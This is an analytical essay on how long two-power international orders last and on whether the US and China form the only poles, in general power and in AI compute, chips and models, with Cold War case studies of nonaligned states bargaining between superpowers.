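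The Soviet state could have survived giving up the bloc, but elections in 1989 and 1990 had given the leaders of its republics their own claim to authority. Several republics withheld taxes from the central government, which printed money while shops ran out of goods. In August 1991 hard-liners tried to seize power and failed within three days. On 1 December more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine chose independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union over.

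No foreign army took part in the Soviet Union's collapse, but the collapse created a danger that earlier ones had not, because it left long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give theirs up and had sent the last warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

### How long do two-power systems usually last?

Six famous rivalries make a poor sample, because people are more likely to remember a rivalry that lasted. Wilkinson's East Asian data help with this problem because they contain 116 observations of the distribution of power, one every 25 years from 1025 BC to AD 1850. He distinguished among a single great power that could not control other states, a hegemon that could, and an empire that included nearly the whole system.

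Counting his codes gives the following results. The last column leaves out 1850, because his series ends there.

| Wilkinson's category | Observations | Same category 25 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Three great powers | 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Four or more great powers | 32 | 21 of 32 |
| One great power without hegemony | 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Hegemony | 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Universal empire | 12 | 4 of 12 |
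| No great power | 2 | 0 of 2 |

Bipolarity was less durable than every other arrangement that had at least one great power. In the 12 cases where it was gone by the next observation, six had a single great power and six had three or more. Some of these changes were violent. Wilkinson lists the Ming and Manchu states as the two great powers in 1625, and the Manchu replaced the Ming in Beijing in 1644, after famine and rebellion had weakened the Ming. Burma, which he lists with the Ming as the two great powers in 1575, impoverished its people by constantly conscripting them for its wars. They rebelled every year from 1581, and by 1599 the country had broken into warring states.

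These figures count against Waltz's expectation that two-power systems last, at least outside the modern world, but they probably exaggerate how short-lived those systems were. Wilkinson's data stops counting a system as bipolar when a third state becomes strong enough, even if the first two remain strong and hostile. Song and Liao were rivals for 146 years but appear as the only two powers in just one observation. Because the observations are 25 years apart, the data could also miss short two-power periods or a brief interruption in a long one.

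The data also bear on whether balances of power tend to last. One state was on top, as a lone great power, a hegemon or an empire, in 57 of the 116 observations, and two or more great powers shared the top rank in another 57. These totals alone give no reason to call either situation normal.

Other long-run studies mostly agree. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth) collected detailed studies of these older systems. States often failed to combine against a rising conqueror, sometimes because each hoped others would do it. The conqueror's chances of becoming a lasting hegemon depended partly on whether it could govern and tax what it had taken, and on whether new states kept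 entering the system from outside.

*The Far Eastern World Political System*, a separate study of East Asia, also finds that a single great power was the most common arrangement, occurring in eight periods. *The Power Configuration Sequence* finds that the Near East usually had either one great power or many between 1500 and 700 BC. Two-power systems seem to have been fairly unusual in both regions.

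These studies do not support the one-way shift from many powers to one that Deutsch and Singer describe over the long run. Conquerors often gained dominance, but many couldn't keep it. The empires Wilkinson studied often broke up, and in one case the whole region went from a universal empire in 750 to three great powers by 775.

### Allison's sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison used a different sample in *Destined for War* (2017). He found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them led to war. He called this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war that began in 431 BC on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

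Allison's figure, often read as a 75 percent chance of war, depends heavily on which cases he chose. If he missed eight peaceful transitions, for example, including them would lower the share that ended in war to half. Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), criticises how Allison selects and classifies his cases. A search that begins with famous confrontations will tend to miss changes in power that caused little trouble.

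Some of the cases also fit the definition badly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, the American economy was several times larger than Japan's, so Japan was not close to overtaking it. Most of the other cases involved several great powers. Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 is hard to explain without France and Russia. The historian Donald Kagan disputed the original example, arguing that Athenian power was not growing in the years just before the war with Sparta.

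All 12 of Allison's wars began before anyone had used nuclear weapons. The two later cases, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany in the 1990s, stayed peaceful. That fits the view that nuclear weapons make war less likely, but two cases are too few to prove it, and Germany, Britain and France were already allies. His data also track whether a change in power leads to war, so they can't show how long a two-power system lasts.

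### What are the odds of lasting a thousand years?

Suppose a two-power order has the same chance of ending every year, and a half-life of 50 years. This means that it has a 50 percent chance of surviving any 50-year period, or a yearly chance of ending of about 1.4 percent. Its chance of surviving *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/50)

A thousand years contains 20 half-lives, so the chance of lasting that long is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The result is very sensitive to the half-life.

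| Half-life | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 100 years | 1 in 1,024 |
| 200 years | 1 in 32 |
| 500 years | 1 in 4 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 2 |

If two-power systems had a half-life of 50 years, a figure used here only for illustration, about ten of Wilkinson's 14 two-power observations should have been followed by another, but only two were. With the same half-life, a rivalry would have about a one in 16,000 chance of lasting 700 years, as Rome and Persia's did. Two-power systems therefore appear to have very different chances of surviving, partly because scholars disagree about when one has ended.

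Uncertainty about the half-life can greatly change an order's estimated chance of lasting a long time. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the half-life is 50 years but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 1,000. The chance of the order surviving a thousand years is then about 0.5 percent, roughly 5,000 times higher than if the half-life were known to be 50 years. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the half-life is 1,000 years. If the order had already lasted 250 years, the probability of the longer half-life would have risen from 1 percent to about 21 percent.

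A constant yearly chance also ignores changes over time. The risk could fall as two rivals agree on borders and learn to manage crises, or rise as one of them declines. New weapons, and perhaps AI, could raise or lower it. Wilkinson found several periods in East Asia, each with its own pattern of stability, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed risk over three thousand years.

Finally, the calculation covers only the survival of a two-power order. If one power conquers the other, that order ends, but the winner's rule may last much longer. Even if the chance that two powers remain for a thousand years is low, the chance that one of them, or some later empire, does so could be much higher.

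## Are the United States and China the only two poles, in general and in AI?

The history of two-power systems matters today only if the world is now bipolar. Scholars disagree about whether it is, often while looking at the same figures, because they disagree about how strong a state must be to count as a pole. The number of poles determines which of the older arguments about stability apply, but it doesn't by itself make the world stable in any of the four senses.

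### How strong does a great power have to be?

People who doubt that China is a pole usually point out how far it trails the United States. Lind thinks this is the wrong test, because most great powers have trailed the leading state by a long way. She worked out how far in four steps:

- She took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree, with Britain as the leading state in the nineteenth century and the United States from 1900.
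- For each decade, she divided each great power's output, military spending and number of soldiers by the leading state's.
- She called the middle half of the results the normal range, and treated the bottom of that range as the threshold for a great power.
- She checked whether each measure separated the great powers from other countries.

| Measure, as % of the leading state | Normal range | Median | China, 2023 |
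|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

China is above the normal range on both economic measures, and within the range but below the median on both military measures. China's GDP ratio, which is adjusted for the country's lower prices, is also far above the Soviet peak of 44 percent (Lind gives 37 percent in one place). The Soviet Union spent more on its armed forces relative to the United States than China does, but that strained its economy. China spends 2 percent of its output or less on its military and could afford much more.

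Lind rejected GDP per head as a measure because many small, rich countries score as well on it as great powers do. Japan scored at or below the bottom of the normal range just before the Second World War, when nobody doubted it was a great power. An average also hides the most advanced parts of a large country. About 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, which are much richer than most of China.

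Lind's threshold is the bottom of the middle half of the observations for real great powers. A quarter of those observations fall below it on any given measure, so missing it once is weak evidence that a state isn't a great power. But passing it isn't enough to make a state a pole in a two-power system. The list for 1950 to 1990 includes six great powers, among them Britain and France, though almost everyone calls that period bipolar. Lind therefore adds a condition from the political scientist Øystein Tunsjø, that a superpower must also be well ahead of the next state down.

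### Why population counts against China

The measure that multiplies GDP by GDP per head comes from the political scientist Michael Beckley, who wanted to subtract the cost of a large population. If *Y* is a country's GDP and *P* its population, the product is *Y*²/*P*. China's score relative to the United States is therefore

(*Y*<sub>China</sub> / *Y*<sub>US</sub>)² ÷ (*P*<sub>China</sub> / *P*<sub>US</sub>)

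China has about 4.2 times as many people as the United States, so a GDP ratio of 1.30 gives 1.30² ÷ 4.2, or about 40 percent. This is slightly above Lind's 36 percent, probably because of rounding and differences in the data.

If two countries have the same output, the one with twice as many people gets half the score. Beckley reasons that a government has to feed, house and police its people before it can spend anything on power abroad. To equal the United States on this measure, China would need an economy about 2.05 times as large. To reach the 8 percent threshold, it needs about 58 percent of American GDP, while a country with America's population would need 28 percent.

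The choice of prices matters even more. *Bipolarity is Back* (Kupchan 2022) puts China's GDP at 71 percent of America's in 2020 at market exchange rates. It has since slipped to around 65 percent. That gives a score of about 10 percent, which is above Lind's threshold but below her median. Her historical data allow for price differences, so 36 percent is the fairer figure to compare with them. But market rates are a better guide to what China can buy from other countries, including some of the inputs to AI.

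The older Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, has the opposite fault. It averages a country's share of the world total for six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and soldiers. Suppose a poor country has 20 percent of the world's people, city dwellers and soldiers but 2 percent of the other three. It scores 11 percent. A rich country with 5 percent of the people, city dwellers and soldiers and 15 percent of the other three scores 10 percent, so the poor country ranks higher.

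CINC shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, when Soviet technology was falling behind. It also puts China close to the United States in the 1980s, and ranks India third in the world in 2007, well ahead of Germany, France and Britain. The index includes steel production but not the ability to make good computers. The CON index of concentration also relies on data of this kind, which is another reason to be wary of statistical results for recent decades.

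### One pole, several or two?

The best case for a single pole starts with Beckley's historical examples, such as Britain's victory in the Opium War, even though China's economy was much larger in 1839. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that modern military power is even harder to buy quickly, because it depends on technology and experience that take decades to build. They place China well above the other great powers but still below the United States, which they consider the only state able to use force all over the world. Kupchan disagrees with them about the number of poles, but his count of military bases supports their argument. When he wrote, the United States had at least 65 overseas bases and China had one.

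Lind answers that the Soviet Union could not fight the United States everywhere either. It would have lost a surface battle in the Atlantic or an air battle over the Mediterranean. Like China, it had a large military built mainly for its own region. She thinks China has already made it very hard for the United States to bring effective force into East Asia during a war. That judgment is less certain than her economic figures, because China's army has not fought a war since 1979.

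Part of this disagreement is about how to define a pole. The United States is the only one if a pole must be able to fight on the other side of the world, but China also counts if a pole only has to be strong enough to absorb most of the leading state's attention for decades. The Soviet comparison makes the second definition more convincing, since few people would say that the Cold War had only one pole. A defender of unipolarity can still reply that the Soviet Union came much closer to matching American military spending, and that this made the Cold War bipolar.

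Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper argued in 2023 that the world is multipolar. In their favour, the United States and China accounted for only about half of the world's military spending in 2024. Lind accepts their point that capable middle powers will shape events, but none of these countries passes her tests:

- India scores 6 percent on GDP × GDP per head and 8 to 10 percent on military spending.
- Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers, but their military spending is only 5 and 7 percent of America's.
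- Russia is at the low end of the economic range and below both military thresholds, although it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

These positions can change quickly. China scored 2 percent in 1990 and passed the 8 percent threshold twelve years later. Japan went from 6 to 21 percent between 1960 and 1970. Lind expected Germany and Japan to change little, but Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing for defence in 2025. Even so, it would have to spend about $230 billion a year, or 4 to 5 percent of its output, to reach 23 percent of American military spending. The European Union would qualify more easily if it were one state. Its members' combined economy is about as large as China's at market exchange rates, but they have no single army or foreign policy.

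Tunsjø, Kupchan and the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong all count two poles, and Yan says the world became bipolar in 2019. Their best evidence is how far China is ahead of the third-ranked country. By Kupchan's figures for 2019 and 2020, Japan's GDP was 34 percent of China's, and its spending on research and development was 36 percent of China's. India's military spending was 29 percent of China's. China's research spending had risen from 47 to 84 percent of America's in nine years.

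These figures support the view that there are two poles of unequal strength. The evidence that China is well ahead of the third country is stronger than the evidence that it is nearly level with the United States, and a two-power system requires only the gap between China and the third country.

### Who has the computing power?

The gap between the top two is much wider in AI. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China therefore has roughly 14 percent as much as the United States. That is below Lind's 17 percent threshold for GDP, but there is no list of past "compute powers" from which to work out a threshold for AI.

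An earlier count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, put the United States' share at about 75 percent and China's at 15, Epoch AI reports. China's share didn't necessarily fall between that count and the later one, because the earlier count covers large clusters that researchers could identify, while the later one uses customs records to follow chips. A third method counts chips by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that ownership differs from location and use, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China.

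All the Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Researchers compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 percent. Its share would be about 9 percent under the lowest smuggling estimate and 17 percent under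 the highest. Smuggling therefore adds substantially to China's compute but does not bring it close to the United States' level.

China's largest data centres are also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

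The rest of the world has about 18 percent of AI compute, more than China. But American companies own some of it, and many countries share the remainder. Traditional leaders in scientific computing, such as Germany, Japan and France, have very little. Training is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database.

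### Who makes the chips?

The gap in chip production is wider than the gap in compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

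The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips would probably remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, because China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits under export controls. IFP, an American think tank, also blames Chinese shortages mainly on US and allied export controls on chip-making equipment.

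For some uses, Huawei's chips are less far behind than their peak speed suggests. Running a trained model often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data, and Huawei's newest chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. Huawei also joins 384 chips into one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But its software is less mature, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

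The United States can't make these chips alone either. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are among the most important memory suppliers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China depends on some of the same companies. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

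In AI, neither the United States nor China has the self-reliance that Waltz valued in a two-power world. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply chain.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not poles because they are not among the strongest states, even though each could stop much of the world's chip production. They rely on the United States for security and on one another for parts, and none has used its position to build a leading AI industry.

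### How far behind are Chinese models?

China does much better on the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Other estimates for 2026 are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. Both organisations have reasons to prefer their own answer, but their estimates differ by only a few months.

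Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores rise. On the Epoch index, for instance, 8 points is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score, but it is about seven months of progress, since the top score rises by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

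The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag in months also depends on the method. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April, and a Chinese model scored 150 in September. The Chinese model is five months behind counting from the first American model that beat it, eight months behind counting from the last one that scored lower, and about seven months behind if one draws a line between the two American scores.

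The same issue affects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which include several of the strongest Chinese models. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, but also by 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

An average can also hide weaknesses in particular skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did significantly worse than the newest frontier models on hacking tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For a government interested in military power, that gap in hacking may matter more than the gap in average performance.

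Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, even though the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and if American compute grew at that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 20 months. Chinese developers can save compute by learning from published research and from the behaviour of American models. They are also competing with individual American companies, none of which has the whole country's compute. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share is growing.

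If their share keeps growing, the shortage of chips may hurt China more. CFR, an American think tank, suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models may already be widening, because American companies are using AI to speed up their own research. A seven-month lag would matter much more if progress became very fast.

### Talent, money and the overall pattern

China is strong in AI research. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented ones. China also publishes 41 percent of the top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's figures.

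The United States and China are also getting closer in the number of notable models they produce. Segal counts 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European models for 2024, and newer figures in Caixin Global are 50 American and 30 Chinese. China's total therefore rose from 38 to 60 percent of the American total in about a year. But these counts depend on the definition of "notable", and 30 good models aren't necessarily worth more than one better model.

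American companies have far more money than Chinese ones. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in the latest yearly figures, although comparing private investment alone is unfair to China, because the Chinese state also funds AI. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have less sales revenue to spend on the next round of chips.

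| Measure | United States | China | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | One leader |
| Output of the main chip designer in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | One leader, dependent on Taiwan and South Korea |
| AI revenue of leading companies | 100 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | About 10 (six companies) | One leader |
| Best models since 2023 | At the frontier | 7 months behind on average | Two, with a steady leader |
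| Notable models, latest count | 50 | 30 | Two |
| Compute used to train frontier models | Nearly all, together with China | Nearly all, together with the US | Two, far ahead of the rest |

Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". That is right if a pole is a country that can build models close to the frontier, since no third country does so at the same scale. It is less convincing if a pole must be able to supply and run AI on the largest scale, which only the United States can do. China's place as the second AI power therefore depends on getting unusually good results from limited hardware, which may be harder to sustain than a large economy or army.

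### Do companies count as poles?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They averaged 14 percent each, so a typical one may own more than all the companies in China combined. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known laboratories, are in a weaker position because they rent most of the compute they use.

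Segal argues that such companies are becoming geopolitical actors. They understand the technology better than the officials who regulate it, and they could cut a weak state off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes. They also far outspend the government. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024.

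But companies can't protect themselves from a state that decides to use force or law against them. They need its courts, electricity and export licences. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The armed forces were using the company's Claude model in operations against Iran at the time. The government could punish Anthropic despite evidently needing its product, and Anthropic had no comparable way to punish the government.

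So the companies are not poles, but they make it harder to say how much AI power the United States has as a state. Much of America's 72 percent belongs to competing companies that may refuse to do what the government wants. Segal writes that in China the Communist Party sets the strategy and steers companies towards it, and he considers the stability of that relationship an advantage. If he is right, the gap between the AI power the two governments can use is somewhat smaller than the gap between the two countries as a whole.

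### What would change the count?

China's status as a pole in general power is fairly secure. To fall below Lind's economic threshold, its GDP would have to drop from 130 to about 58 percent of America's, and slower growth alone would take a very long time to cause that. Lind thinks only domestic political upheaval is likely to remove China from the top rank in the foreseeable future. India is the most likely third pole. It would have to raise its economic score from 6 to 8 percent, which is quite possible. It would also have to raise its military spending from at most 10 percent of America's to 23 percent, which would require a very different policy.

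The conclusion that there are two poles is easier to overturn in AI than in general. If the best Chinese models fell more than 14 months behind the frontier and stayed there, the lag would be longer than any since 2023, and it would be more accurate to say AI has one pole. If a developer in a third country repeatedly came as close to the frontier as Chinese developers do, there would be a case for three.

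The best evidence of a more secure second pole would be a frontier model that a Chinese company trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Even if the claim is true, a large number of parameters alone does not make a model as capable as the best American ones.

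American policy could also narrow the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these exports would raise China's stock from around 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. TIME reports that Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips. Blocking them would make sense if China's leaders care about independence as well as capability, because imported chips would make China stronger in AI but leave its future supply under American control.

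## Can third states stay out of a two-power order?

A world with two poles does not force every other state to join one of them. During the Cold War, dozens of governments tried nonalignment, the policy of joining neither rival bloc, with very mixed results. Stability here means a single state's chance of surviving as an independent country. Its freedom to set its own policies also matters, since a formally independent government can have little say over them.

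### Bargaining with two patrons

A state that both superpowers want can ask each of them for more than it could get from one alone. Let *b* be the most that the rival would give a small state for changing sides, in money, arms or protection. Changing sides has a cost, *s*, because soldiers have to learn to use new weapons and factories need new suppliers. The old patron may also punish the defector, and *h* is the harm the small state expects from that. To keep the small state, its patron has to give it at least

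*b* − *s* − *h*

If *b* is 10, *s* is 2 and *h* is 3, the patron has to give 5. If *h* rises to 9, that amount falls to −1, so the small state would stay even if it got nothing and had to make a small concession.

The threat to leave also has to be believable. An anti-communist dictator who hinted that he might join the Soviet camp was usually bluffing, because his own supporters would have overthrown him. To keep a state on its side, a patron may tolerate that state's independent foreign policy instead of offering aid, and some governments value that independence more than money.

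### Yugoslavia and Egypt

Stalin forced Yugoslavia out of the Soviet bloc in June 1948 because its leader, Josip Broz Tito, would not take orders. He had the other communist parties expel it from their joint organisation, the Cominform. The bloc then cut off its trade with Yugoslavia, which had been about half of the country's total. The United States saw the value of a communist country outside Soviet control and gave it more than a billion dollars in food, loans and weapons over the following decade, without requiring it to hold free elections or join NATO.

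After Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev flew to Belgrade in 1955 and accepted that there were different roads to socialism. Yugoslavia then received Soviet credits as well as American wheat. Khrushchev suspended the credits in 1958 after an ideological quarrel, but the suspension hurt Yugoslavia much less than the blockade had, because it had other partners by then.

When Hungary tried to become neutral in 1956, it lacked advantages that Yugoslavia had. Yugoslavia had no border with the Soviet Union and no Soviet garrison, its communists had a large army of former partisans, and Western supplies could reach its coast. Even so, Tito privately accepted the second Soviet invasion of Hungary. Yugoslavia's independence also did little for Yugoslavs who wanted a different party in power.

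Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt played the superpowers against each other more deliberately. He could not get American weapons on terms he would accept, so in September 1955 he announced that he would buy Soviet ones through Czechoslovakia. Within three months the United States and Britain offered about $70 million towards a high dam on the Nile at Aswan, alongside a World Bank loan of $200 million. The United States withdrew its offer in July 1956, after Nasser had recognised communist China, and a week later he nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union eventually lent Egypt roughly $325 million for the dam. For several years while Soviet engineers were building it, the United States also sold Egypt grain on easy terms, and by the early 1960s it supplied about half of the country's wheat.

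This position weakened as Egypt needed more help. President Lyndon Johnson began renewing the grain sales for only a few months at a time to pressure Nasser. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force. Nasser broke off relations with Washington, and only Moscow was willing to replace the planes. By 1970 Soviet crews were operating many of Egypt's air defences.

Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, expelled most of the Soviet military personnel in July 1972, partly because Moscow was slow to provide the weapons he wanted. The United States gave him nothing in return at the time. But Soviet deliveries increased over the next year, and Egypt used the weapons against Israel in October 1973. The Soviet response fits the bargaining logic, since Egypt had just shown it might leave and Moscow had to offer more to keep it. Egypt took most of the rest of the decade to move to the American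 side.

### Finland's limited independence

Finland had much less room to bargain. It had fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, lost about a tenth of its territory and still shared a long border with it. It turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan in 1947. In a 1948 treaty, it promised to resist, with Soviet help if necessary, any attack on the Soviet Union that Germany or its allies made through Finland. The treaty also acknowledged Finland's wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers.

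Finland kept free elections and a market economy, but Moscow could punish the country severely for some of its political choices. In 1958 Moscow disliked a new coalition government, so it withdrew its ambassador and stopped trade talks, and the government resigned within four months. In 1961, during a presidential campaign, Moscow asked Finland for military consultations. The main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew, and Kekkonen, whom Moscow trusted, stayed in office until 1982.

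In the formula, *h* was very large for Finland and *b* was small, because no Western power was likely to fight for it. This explains why Finland got so little for its good behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the country kept so much of its independence. The Finnish army had shown that conquering the country would mean heavy losses. An occupation might also have driven neutral Sweden into NATO, so leaving Finland alone was useful to Moscow. A weak state can therefore be fairly safe, even without a rival offer, if the stronger state would lose more than it gained by controlling it.

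### Somalia and Ethiopia trade patrons

Somalia and Ethiopia, neighbours in the Horn of Africa, both changed sides in 1977. At the start of the year Somalia had Soviet weapons and advisers and let the Soviet navy use the port of Berbera. Ethiopia's new military government still had American weapons, but its relations with Washington were collapsing. In April the government closed the main American facilities in the country, and in May its leader, Mengistu, went to Moscow for arms.

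Soviet leaders hoped to keep both Somalia and Ethiopia as allies. In March 1977 Fidel Castro met the leaders of the two countries and proposed a socialist federation, but Somalia wanted the Ogaden, an Ethiopian region where most people were Somali, and invaded in July. The United States had hinted that it might supply Somalia with defensive weapons, then held back because it did not want to arm an invader. Somalia still expelled its Soviet advisers in November. The Soviet Union and Cuba gave Ethiopia their full support, and the Somali army withdrew the following March.

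Somalia broke with the Soviet Union before it had a firm offer from the United States, and its army depended on Soviet spare parts. The United States gave it aid from 1980 in return for access to Berbera, but by then Somalia had lost the war. Switching patrons was also hard for Ethiopia, whose soldiers knew American weapons, but the Soviet Union was willing to cover the cost. Moscow preferred the larger country once it had to choose. The exchange left the regional balance between the superpowers roughly unchanged, while the two poor countries fought a war on a scale that neither could have paid for alone.

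### What did Bandung and the Non-Aligned Movement achieve?

Smaller states also tried to resist the blocs together. In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. Many were not neutral. Turkey, for example, belonged to NATO, and China was allied with the Soviet Union. Turkey and India were both able to sign the final statement because it combined each country's right to defend itself, alone or with others, with a request not to use defence arrangements to serve the interests of the big powers.

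The Non-Aligned Movement, which 25 states founded in Belgrade in September 1961, was more selective. Its rules said members should not belong to multilateral alliances that arose from the great powers' conflicts, but left some room for bilateral deals. Its leaders included Tito, Nasser and Jawaharlal Nehru of India. The members sent letters to Kennedy and Khrushchev urging them to negotiate, but the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on the day the conference opened.

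These governments were most effective when their aims depended more on votes than on weapons. In 1960, African and Asian states got the United Nations General Assembly to call for an end to colonial rule, with no votes against. They helped isolate South Africa over apartheid, and many pressed for the UN's first conference on trade and development, held in 1964. Belonging to a large group also made refusing an alliance more respectable for a new country.

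The Non-Aligned Movement could not protect its members. When China attacked India in October 1962, Nehru asked the United States for fighter squadrons, while most of his nonaligned partners stayed neutral. Somalia and Ethiopia, both founding members, later fought a war that troops from Cuba, another founding member, helped decide. Members also never bargained for aid as a group, because they often wanted the same loans and weapons and each did better by making its own deal. Their enemies were so different that a joint threat to change sides would not have been believable.

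### When could a state play both sides?

These cases suggest four conditions that affect the formula. Distance from a superpower makes punishment harder and so lowers *h*. Size makes a state more valuable and harder to coerce. A contested position, such as along a canal or between two blocs, raises *b*. Low switching costs keep *s* small.

| State | Distance and size | Contested? | Switching costs | Result |
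|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | No Soviet border, strong army | Yes | High in 1948, then lower | Aid from both |
| Egypt before 1967 | Distant, largest Arab state | Yes | Fairly low | Aid from both |
| Egypt, 1967–1972 | The same | Yes | High | Dependence on Moscow |
| Finland | Long Soviet border, small | Barely | High | Self-rule within Soviet limits |
| Ethiopia in 1977 | Distant, large | Yes | High, but Moscow paid | A new patron |
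| Somalia in 1977 | Distant, smaller | Less after it invaded | High | War lost with no patron |

Egypt is the most useful comparison because its freedom fell sharply when it came to depend on a single arms supplier, while its location and size stayed the same. Six famous cases can't show how much each condition matters on average, but they suggest that a state's position can weaken quickly if it runs short of something that only one side will sell.

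### American and Chinese offers in AI

Governments that want advanced AI now have offers from both Washington and Beijing. Pax Silica, an American-led group, aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing infrastructure for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity.

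Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the US-led Pax Silica in January. The Emirati minister who signed said that members get access to technology that many countries lack, though "in a very structured way", and faster approval for investments in the United States (The National, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026). India signed in February. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Argentina, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Finland are also members (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

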